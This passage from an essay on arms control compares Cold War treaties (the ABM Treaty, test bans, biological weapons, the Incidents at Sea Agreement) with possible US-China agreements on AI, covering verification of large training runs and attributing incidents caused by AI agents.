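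The distinction matters when a party breaks its promise. Suppose two countries both refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, one because of fallout and the other because of the cost. If the second resumes testing, the first still has its own reason to abstain, although it may feel less safe. In an exchange, the injured party loses what it was promised in return. Many non-nuclear countries have complained for decades that the nuclear powers haven't disarmed, and they cite this to resist new obligations. Most have still kept their side of the bargain, probably because they also have their own reasons to want fewer nuclear powers.

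Real agreements often combine shared limits with an exchange of concessions. The ABM Treaty imposed the same limits on the United States and the Soviet Union, but Washington accepted it along with a freeze on offensive missiles that it wanted from Moscow. In an AI agreement, the United States and China might both ban self-copying systems for their own reasons, and separately exchange American chips for Chinese acceptance of inspections. If they put everything into a single bargain, a dispute about chips could end a ban that both governments still wanted. Keeping the ban separate would protect it, but the exchange could then no longer be used to persuade a government that was less keen on the ban.

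### Where AI differs from weapons that can be counted

Finland's destruction of a million mines was permanent, but if a company deletes a forbidden AI model, somebody may still have a copy. The governments that signed the test ban also controlled every nuclear weapon their countries had, while private companies build most of the leading AI models and sell access to them. AI also develops faster. Kissinger could postpone the question of lasers in 1971 because it was more than a decade away, but negotiators who postponed a similar question about AI might face it before their treaty came into force.

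Arms control depends less on counting than these contrasts suggest. Biological weapons, like AI, can't be usefully counted, since a small sample can grow into a large stock and much of the equipment has peaceful uses. This makes the Soviet biological weapons programme the most worrying precedent for AI. AI may be easier to check than biology in one respect, because training the largest models takes big data centres full of specialised chips, which are much harder to hide than a fermenter. This only helps with rules about large-scale training, not with what people do with a model once they have it.

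Counting weapons didn't settle the worst disputes, even when the weapons were easy to count. In 1985 the United States and the Soviet Union each knew how many missile defence sites the other had, but they disagreed about what the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty forbade in testing systems nobody had yet built. AI negotiators should expect similar disputes, so the difficult cases they compare before signing should include systems that don't exist yet, even if this reveals something about their research plans.

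Rules of conduct don't require counting, which makes the Incidents at Sea Agreement an attractive model. Lonergan looks to Cold War confidence-building measures for guidance on the new AI channel, although she warns that the technology raises problems of its own. One is identifying who is responsible for an incident. A ship that harasses a destroyer can be identified by its flag and the number on its side, but an AI agent that breaks into a power company's network might belong to a navy, a criminal gang or a careless start-up, and the victim may not find out which for weeks. Before two governments could review such incidents each year, they would need a way to establish whose agent was involved, such as access logs that companies had to keep and could show to investigators.
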